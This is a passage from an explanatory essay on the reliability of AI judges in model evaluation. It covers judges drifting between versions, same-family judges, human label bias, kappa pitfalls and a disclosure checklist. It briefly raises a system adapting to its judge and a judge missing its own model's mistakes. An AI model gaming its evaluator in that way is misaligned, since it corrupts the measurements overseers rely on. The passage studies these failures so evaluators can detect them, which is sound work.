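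Developers can also learn from the scores. Suppose a team submits 20 equally good variants to a hidden test whose standard error is 2 points, and reports only the highest-scoring one. If the errors are independent, the reported score will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Limiting submissions, or confirming the winner on a second hidden set, protects against this.

A judge's validation expires as developers build systems around it, so evaluators need new labels for each generation of systems. They also need to notice when the judge itself changes, because companies sometimes update the models behind their services without announcing it, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity*. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) audits judges of different sizes and release dates from two model families, and warns against drawing general rules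 from so few. Evaluators can detect a change in the judge by having it mark the same set of old outputs before each round and checking whether the marks differ.

Human ratings are harder to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of AI on European executives' decisions, relied on experts and notes that another group would have given different numbers. Adding new models to the test also becomes harder as the original experts become unavailable. Asking new experts to rate some of the old outputs would show how much of a change in the numbers comes from the raters.

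### When the same model can serve as judge

Many developers never use an unrelated judge. hamel.dev's *Can I use the same model* (2025), part of a guide for AI product builders, says that using the same model for a task and its evaluation is usually fine, because the judge does a different job and the important test is its agreement with people. The guide recommends asking the judge narrow yes-or-no questions and aiming for high rates of both correct approvals and correct rejections on labelled outputs that the developers did not use to write its prompt. It suggests trying another model only if agreement is poor, since adding a supplier takes work.

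This is good advice for a question like "Did the reply state the refund deadline?" A person can check the answer, and the developer mainly wants to find faulty replies in one product. The labels should be for replies from the current system, and nobody should have trained or selected that system to score well with the judge.

Statistical correction is not enough to compare the judge's own model family with a rival unless people have labelled outputs from both. It is also imprecise when failures are rare. If a chatbot fails 5% of the time, 200 labelled replies contain about 10 failures. A judge that catches 9 of them has a measured detection rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 98%. Earlier experiments found that a strong model can be right in nearly all its verdicts and still miss most of its own mistakes. A developer therefore has to look for extra failures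 to label, perhaps by reviewing complaints, before relying on such a judge for safety.

### People as an imperfect anchor

Human labels reduce circularity, but they can also be wrong. In PRISM-X, people tended to rank more flattering conversations higher. If raters approve 5% of replies only because the replies flatter them, prediction-powered inference will produce a rate that is 5 percentage points too high, and the standard error will not reflect this bias. Goel and colleagues note that some biases of AI judges also occur in human annotators, so a person and an AI judge may agree because they share a bias.

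People's errors seem to be more independent of each other than AI judges' errors are. On Kohli's three datasets, the effective number of votes was between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators and between 2.2 and 2.5 for the AI judges. But the standard of correctness was the majority view of 100 people, so an error that most people make would count as correct. On questions of taste or values there may be no single right answer, and a majority label leaves out the minority's view.

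Annotators may also consult a chatbot. If a tenth of the labels in the earlier example were copies of the judge's verdicts, the measured error would fall from 11 points to 9.9, and the corrected rate would rise from 61% to 62.1%. If all of them were copies, the correction would be zero. Showing annotators the judge's verdict before they label could have a similar effect.

Teams can reduce these problems by hiding AI verdicts from annotators, having several people label the same outputs, and having experts label a subset. Dorner and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference also works when crowdworkers replace the AI judge and experts supply the trusted labels. If no expert can tell whether an answer is right, as may happen when models are more capable than their overseers, there are no trusted labels to use for the correction.

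### What a paper should disclose

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers and proposed a minimum protocol for using them. Researchers should correct agreement for chance, show each pair of answers in both orders, repeat the test at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. If a judge's repeatability is above 95%, they should also check whether it favours one position. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in the study, 0.992, but also the strongest position bias.

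The two-benchmark rule has good support. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on a benchmark of human preferences but near the bottom on one that has correct answers.

The case for correcting agreement for chance needs more care. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on the preference benchmark corresponds to a Cohen's κ of about 0.48, and they put chance agreement at about a third. With that rate of chance agreement, 85% would give a κ of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. The 85% excludes comparisons that people called ties, and κ presumably includes them, which may explain much of the gap.

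κ can also mislead when one outcome is rare, as Zhao and colleagues note. Suppose two raters each reject 5 of 100 replies but never the same one. They agree on 90 replies, yet κ is slightly below zero. Unsafe replies are often this rare, so a paper should print the full table of counts, as in the chatbot examples above, and let readers calculate the measure they need.

The protocol has no step for checking whether the judge is related to the system, so a related judge could pass every step. For readers to be able to check for circularity, a paper needs to report more than the protocol covers.

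| What to report | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|
| The models that wrote the training data, test questions and simulated users, and the models that judged | Whether the method and the test share an origin |
| Any use of the judge to train, filter or select the system | Whether the system had a chance to adapt to the judge |
| Results for each generator and judge separately | Whether a gain depends on one related pair |
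| The number of human labels, and how the team chose the outputs to label | Whether a correction covers the systems under test |
| The judge's wrong approvals and wrong rejections for each system | Whether the judge favours one of them |
| Who the annotators were, and whether they saw or used AI verdicts | Whether the human labels are independent |
| The judge's exact version, prompt and date of use | Whether a later result is comparable |

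Such a disclosure can be short. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, reports that human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases and that a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. It adds that every agent and judge came from one model family, and says the most valuable follow-up would be to repeat one of its results with another family. Readers can see from this that its agreement figures mostly measure how well one model agrees with another.
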